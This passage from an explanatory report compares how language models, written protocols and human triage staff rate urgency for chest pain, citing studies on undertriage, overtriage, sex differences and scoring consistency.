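The participants were acting out illnesses, and someone in real pain might ask and answer differently. The models were also older than the one behind ChatGPT Health, as OpenAI's spokesperson seems to have said about this trial, and newer models may ask better questions. But the finding matters for heart attacks, because a woman may mention the pressure in her chest only if someone asks.

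### Since February

OpenAI has changed its models since the test. It reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026 to all users, including free users, did substantially better than GPT-5.3 Instant on the company's own health evaluations. These use realistic conversations and rubrics written by physicians, and they assess, among other things, whether the model tells people to seek care when they should. On July 23, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began rolling out its health feature to US users, who can connect their medical records and Apple Health data.

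Connected records could improve or worsen triage. In the February study, including test results in the message raised overall accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mostly because ChatGPT Health stopped sending people with minor complaints to the doctor. But it undertriaged 56.2% of emergencies with test results and 46.9% without them, although that difference could be chance. A record full of normal readings might lead a model to underestimate a problem that began an hour ago.

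No independent group seems to have published a retest of the product itself. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not run one because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work. Mount Sinai says its team plans to test updated versions and to extend its tests to children's care, medication safety and languages other than English.

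## Chest pain advice with a hospital protocol in the prompt

In the February test, ChatGPT Health answered using only the patient's message and its training. In a 2026 study at one hospital, the prompt also included the hospital's chest pain policy. Adding the policy brought the models' answers closer to the physicians', but their errors changed from mostly overtriage to mostly undertriage.

### Thirty-one patients

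In *Policy-Anchored Evaluation of Large Language Model Disposition Recommendations for ED Chest Pain*, Lutz, Teigman and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 21 real emergency cases and 10 invented ones of borderline risk. The models recommended where each patient should go next, choosing from five levels: discharge, observation, an ordinary ward, a ward with continuous heart monitoring (telemetry), and intensive care or the catheterization laboratory. This decision comes later than triage but, as in triage, a model can choose a level that is too low or too high. An emergency physician set the correct level for each case by applying the hospital's chest pain policy, and a second physician reviewed the cases.

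Five AI configurations then answered. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with no documents. Three received the 2021 national guideline and the hospital's policy in different ways. The fifth was OpenEvidence, a medical tool that bases its answers on published literature.

Lutz and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. If $\bar d$ is the average number of levels between two ratings and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then on a five-level scale

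$$\text{AC2} = 1 - \frac{\bar d}{4(1-p_e)}$$

Here $p_e$ can be at most 0.6, so $\bar d$ is at least 1.6 × (1 − AC2). The two physicians agreed on 30 of 31 cases, for an AC2 of 0.98. GPT-5.5 without documents scored 0.31, so it was at least 1.1 levels from the physician on average. The best configuration received the documents in the chat with each case and scored 0.53, so it was at least 0.75 levels away on average.

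| Configuration | AC2 | Same level as the physician | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no documents | 0.31 | 6 | 22 | 3 |
| Guideline and policy, all cases in one batch | 0.45 | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| OpenEvidence | 0.49 | 11 | 6 | 14 |

Without documents, GPT-5.5 put 77% of patients in telemetry or intensive care, compared with 26% for the physician. With the documents, the batch configuration matched the physician almost twice as often, but it undertriaged 14 patients instead of 3.

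With 31 cases, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The interval is 0.10 to 0.52 for GPT-5.5 without documents and 0.39 to 0.68 for the best configuration. The change in the direction of the errors is harder to attribute to chance. But the hospital's policy may not have caused it, because OpenEvidence, which apparently worked from the literature alone, split its errors in exactly the same way.

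The physicians' near-perfect agreement also has a narrow meaning, because both knew the policy and were judging cases against it. The first physician's ratings agreed less well with where the 21 real patients had gone (0.81), and the study did not use the patients' later health to decide who was right.

### A level of care the hospital did not have

Lutz and colleagues trace the undertriage mainly to the models sending patients to an observation pathway, which the hospital does not have. At other hospitals, observation usually means some hours of monitoring and repeat tests without a full admission. The pathway in the models' answers probably came from the national guideline or from medical writing in general.

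The scoring scale did include observation, as the level between discharge and an ordinary ward. A physician who kept to the policy would never choose it, so a model that did was always wrong. The error counted as undertriage if the patient belonged on a ward and as overtriage if the patient could go home. Some of the undertriage is therefore a mismatch between the model's options and the hospital's, much like the missing letter for same-day care in the ChatGPT Health test. But one-step mismatches can't explain all of the errors. By the formula above, the batch configuration's 20 errors add up to at least 27 levels, so the model placed some patients two or more levels from where the physician did.

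The researchers recommend restricting a model to the options the hospital has. The model could then no longer choose observation, which the hospital doesn't offer. It would have to either admit the patients it had placed in observation to a ward, which would correct the error, or discharge them, which would make it worse. A model's choice between the two needs testing before a hospital relies on the restriction.

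### Permission to send someone home

If the prompt contains only a patient's report of chest pressure, there is always a reason to recommend more care, because the cause might be an infarction. A hospital protocol adds a category of patients who may leave. If the model can fit the patient into that category, the protocol gives it an approved reason to lower the urgency.

Such categories are often based on the HEART score, which gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Heston and Lewis (2024) explain in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* that patients who score 3 or less are at low risk, and about 2% of them have a major cardiac event within roughly six weeks.

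If the woman of 48 with chest pressure and nausea smokes, and her ECG and first troponin result are normal, she gets one point for age and one for smoking. A history judged moderately suspicious brings her total to 3, and she may go home, while one judged highly suspicious brings it to 4, and she needs further tests. Sex is not part of the score, but it might influence the person or model judging her history, and here that judgment decides whether she may go home. Testing models on pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's sex, with and without a HEART-based protocol in the prompt, would show whether this happens. No such test seems to exist.

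Some protocols lower urgency on purpose. Reuter, Lesh and colleagues (2024) report in *Rapid outpatient evaluation for emergency department patients with intermediate risk chest pain* that an outpatient pathway for patients with HEART scores of 4 or 5 safely reduced admissions. A model with that pathway in its prompt would be right to send such a patient home, but the same answer would be undertriage at a hospital that admits these patients.

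Instructions can also make a model's advice more urgent. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of 11 models on triage advice for patients, Mistral Large 3 undertriaged 32.6% of cases without the benchmark's prompt and 9.6% with it, while its overtriage rate barely changed (25.9% without and 27.4% with). By default, Mistral undertriaged often and GPT-5.5 hardly at all, so perhaps guidance mostly reduces whichever error a model already tends to make.

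### Triage assistants with a script

People used written protocols to triage chest pain long before language models did. In the Netherlands, anyone who needs a family doctor at night or on a weekend phones an out-of-hours service, where a triage assistant works through a protocol on a computer. After checking consciousness and breathing, the assistant asks seven questions about the pain, and the program calculates an urgency from U1 (send an ambulance) to U5 (advice only). The assistant can change the urgency after consulting a doctor. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* notes that experts wrote the chest pain protocol by consensus and that nobody validated it before it was introduced.

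The protocol has no question about the patient's sex. Data from three groups of callers show how often it assigned high urgency to people who turned out to have acute coronary syndrome.

| Callers | What counts as high urgency | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,023 callers, 2014–2016, program's rating | U1 or U2 (care within an hour) | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| The same callers, final rating | U1 or U2 | 89.0% | 88.2% |
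| *Are there gender disparities in symptom presentation or triage of patients* (2019) | High urgency | 22 of 23 | 30 of 34 |
| *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes*, callers in 2017 | U1 only | 33 of 46 | 34 of 53 |

Women did worse than men in only one of the four rows, by one point, and their better results in the other three could be chance. Nurses in Victoria, however, rated women with infarctions as less urgent than men. Asking everyone the same questions may have helped the Dutch women, but the studies can't show that. They leave out anyone whose main complaint was not about the chest, and they would not count an infarction that no doctor diagnosed. The 2017 study has outcomes for only 82% of its callers.

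Women in the 2017 study were triaged as urgently as men but had acute coronary syndrome less often, so more of their urgent responses turned out to be unnecessary. The researchers suggest testing whether adding sex to the protocol would improve it.

The first two rows show how much staff reduced the program's misses. By itself, the program missed a quarter of the patients with acute coronary syndrome. Staff raised the urgency of 11.0% of all calls and lowered it for about 2%, which cut the misses to roughly one in nine patients. Human judgment does not always add caution, since staff at a different service in 2017 lowered urgency more often than they raised it. But a model that follows a protocol exactly would reproduce the program's misses.

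In October 2024 the Dutch replaced the protocol with a stricter decision tree, based on a model that had predicted acute coronary syndrome fairly well. Nobody had validated the tree itself on other patients. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* (Manten, Melessen and colleagues, 2026) applied both versions of the protocol, and two simple scores, to the same 280 callers.

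| Rule | Rated urgent, of 280 | Acute coronary syndrome caught, of 13 | Major events caught, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old protocol | 231 | 13 | 35 |
| Marburg Heart Score, 2 points or more | 208 | 11 | 32 |
| INTERCHEST score, 1 point or more | 210 | 11 | 31 |
| Revised protocol | 94 | 7 | 14 |

This is the closest human parallel to the result from Lutz and colleagues. Changing the written rule replaced overtriage with undertriage in the same group of patients. The test probably exaggerates the danger, because the calls came from 2022 and 2023, when assistants were not asking some of the new questions, and the researchers counted every unrecorded symptom as absent. With 13 cases, the revised protocol's true sensitivity could lie anywhere from 25% to 81%.

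Unlike the old protocol, the Marburg score treats men and women differently, giving men a point for age from 55 and women from 65. A 60-year-old man whose pain doesn't get worse when someone presses on his chest scores two points and counts as urgent, while a woman of the same age with the same pain scores one. A model given this score would flip its advice when the patient's sex changed, by following its instructions. The score also gives a point if the patient thinks the heart is the cause, so a woman who blames reflux doesn't get that point.

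### Scoring risk in 2024 and 2026

Heston and Lewis tested whether ChatGPT-4 gave consistent risk scores for chest pain. They generated 10,000 simulated patients described by the items of the HEART score, and another 10,000 for the TIMI score, a seven-item alternative. ChatGPT-4 rated each set five times, in separate sessions. Its average ratings followed the published scores closely (correlations of 0.93 and 0.90), but individual ratings differed from HEART in 48% of cases and from TIMI in 45%. Of its 2,405 low-risk ratings, 581 (24%) were for patients whom HEART scored as moderate or high risk. It rated only 238 patients as moderate or high risk when HEART scored them as low.

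The task let ChatGPT-4 choose its own weights, and these differed in each session. In one session, it treated recent aspirin use as lowering risk, although TIMI adds a point for it. It did much better when asked for a HEART score. *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, a systematic review, cites a test in which ChatGPT-4 put patients in the correct HEART risk group in every run, compared with 81.5% for ChatGPT-3.5.

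Heston and Lewis also described patients to ChatGPT-4 using 44 details and no test results. The model gave being male a small positive weight, about 3% of the total, but in the session they describe, it recommended an ECG first for 64% of men and 65% of women.

A newer model had a similar problem with a different score. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Without being told the score's name, the model gave every item its published number of points in all 20 attempts. The researchers then asked it to classify all 384 possible patients as low, intermediate or high risk, again without naming the score.

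| How the prompt described the patient | Agreement with the score | High-risk patients called low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each finding as present or absent | 41.7% | 24.2% |
| Present findings only, with a line saying the rest were absent | 62.6% | 1.4% |

In nearly all the disagreements, the model put the patient in a lower category than the score did. About a quarter of the patients changed category when the researchers repeated the identical prompt. Heston and Hwang think the most likely cause was the long list of absent findings. This matters for hospitals because notes written to a protocol often consist of such lists. The patients were imaginary, so some of the disagreements with the score may not be medical errors.

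Models can also judge chest pain well without a written score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, trained an open model on records from four Chinese hospitals, using only what patients reported and their vital signs. In 16,428 emergency patients, it detected 95.3% of acute coronary syndromes, compared with 91.0% for a panel of cardiologists. Its training rewarded matching the final diagnosis, so it encouraged copying nurses' ratings less than the Bordeaux model's training did, though any infarctions missed in the final diagnosis would still have introduced errors.

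### Running the protocol question by question

Another approach uses the model only to read the patient's notes, while ordinary software applies the rule. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built from 314 US-style telephone nursing guidelines. GPT-5.2 picks the guideline that fits the complaint and answers each of its questions yes or no. The questions run from the most urgent level of care to the least, and the first "yes" determines the advice, so the model never chooses the urgency.

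On 566 written cases, the system gave the expected advice 95% of the time, against 47% for GPT-5.2 without the guidelines. Overtriage fell from 44% to 2%. The remaining shares imply that undertriage also fell, from about 9% to 3%, so here written guidance reduced both errors. The result may differ from the hospital test because the fixed rule prevents the system from recommending a level of care that the guideline doesn't contain. But the guidelines' publisher, a partner of the developers, wrote each case to test one particular question. The result shows that the system follows the guidelines faithfully, but it is little evidence of whether they are right for a given patient.

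The system also treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. That suits cases written to be complete, but if a woman phones about exhaustion and nausea and the nurse doesn't ask about her chest, the system would answer "no" to every question about chest pressure. Models in *CARE-Bench* also do worst when information is missing. With the benchmark's prompt, they were right in 66.9% of exchanges that contained enough information and in 33.5% of those that did not.
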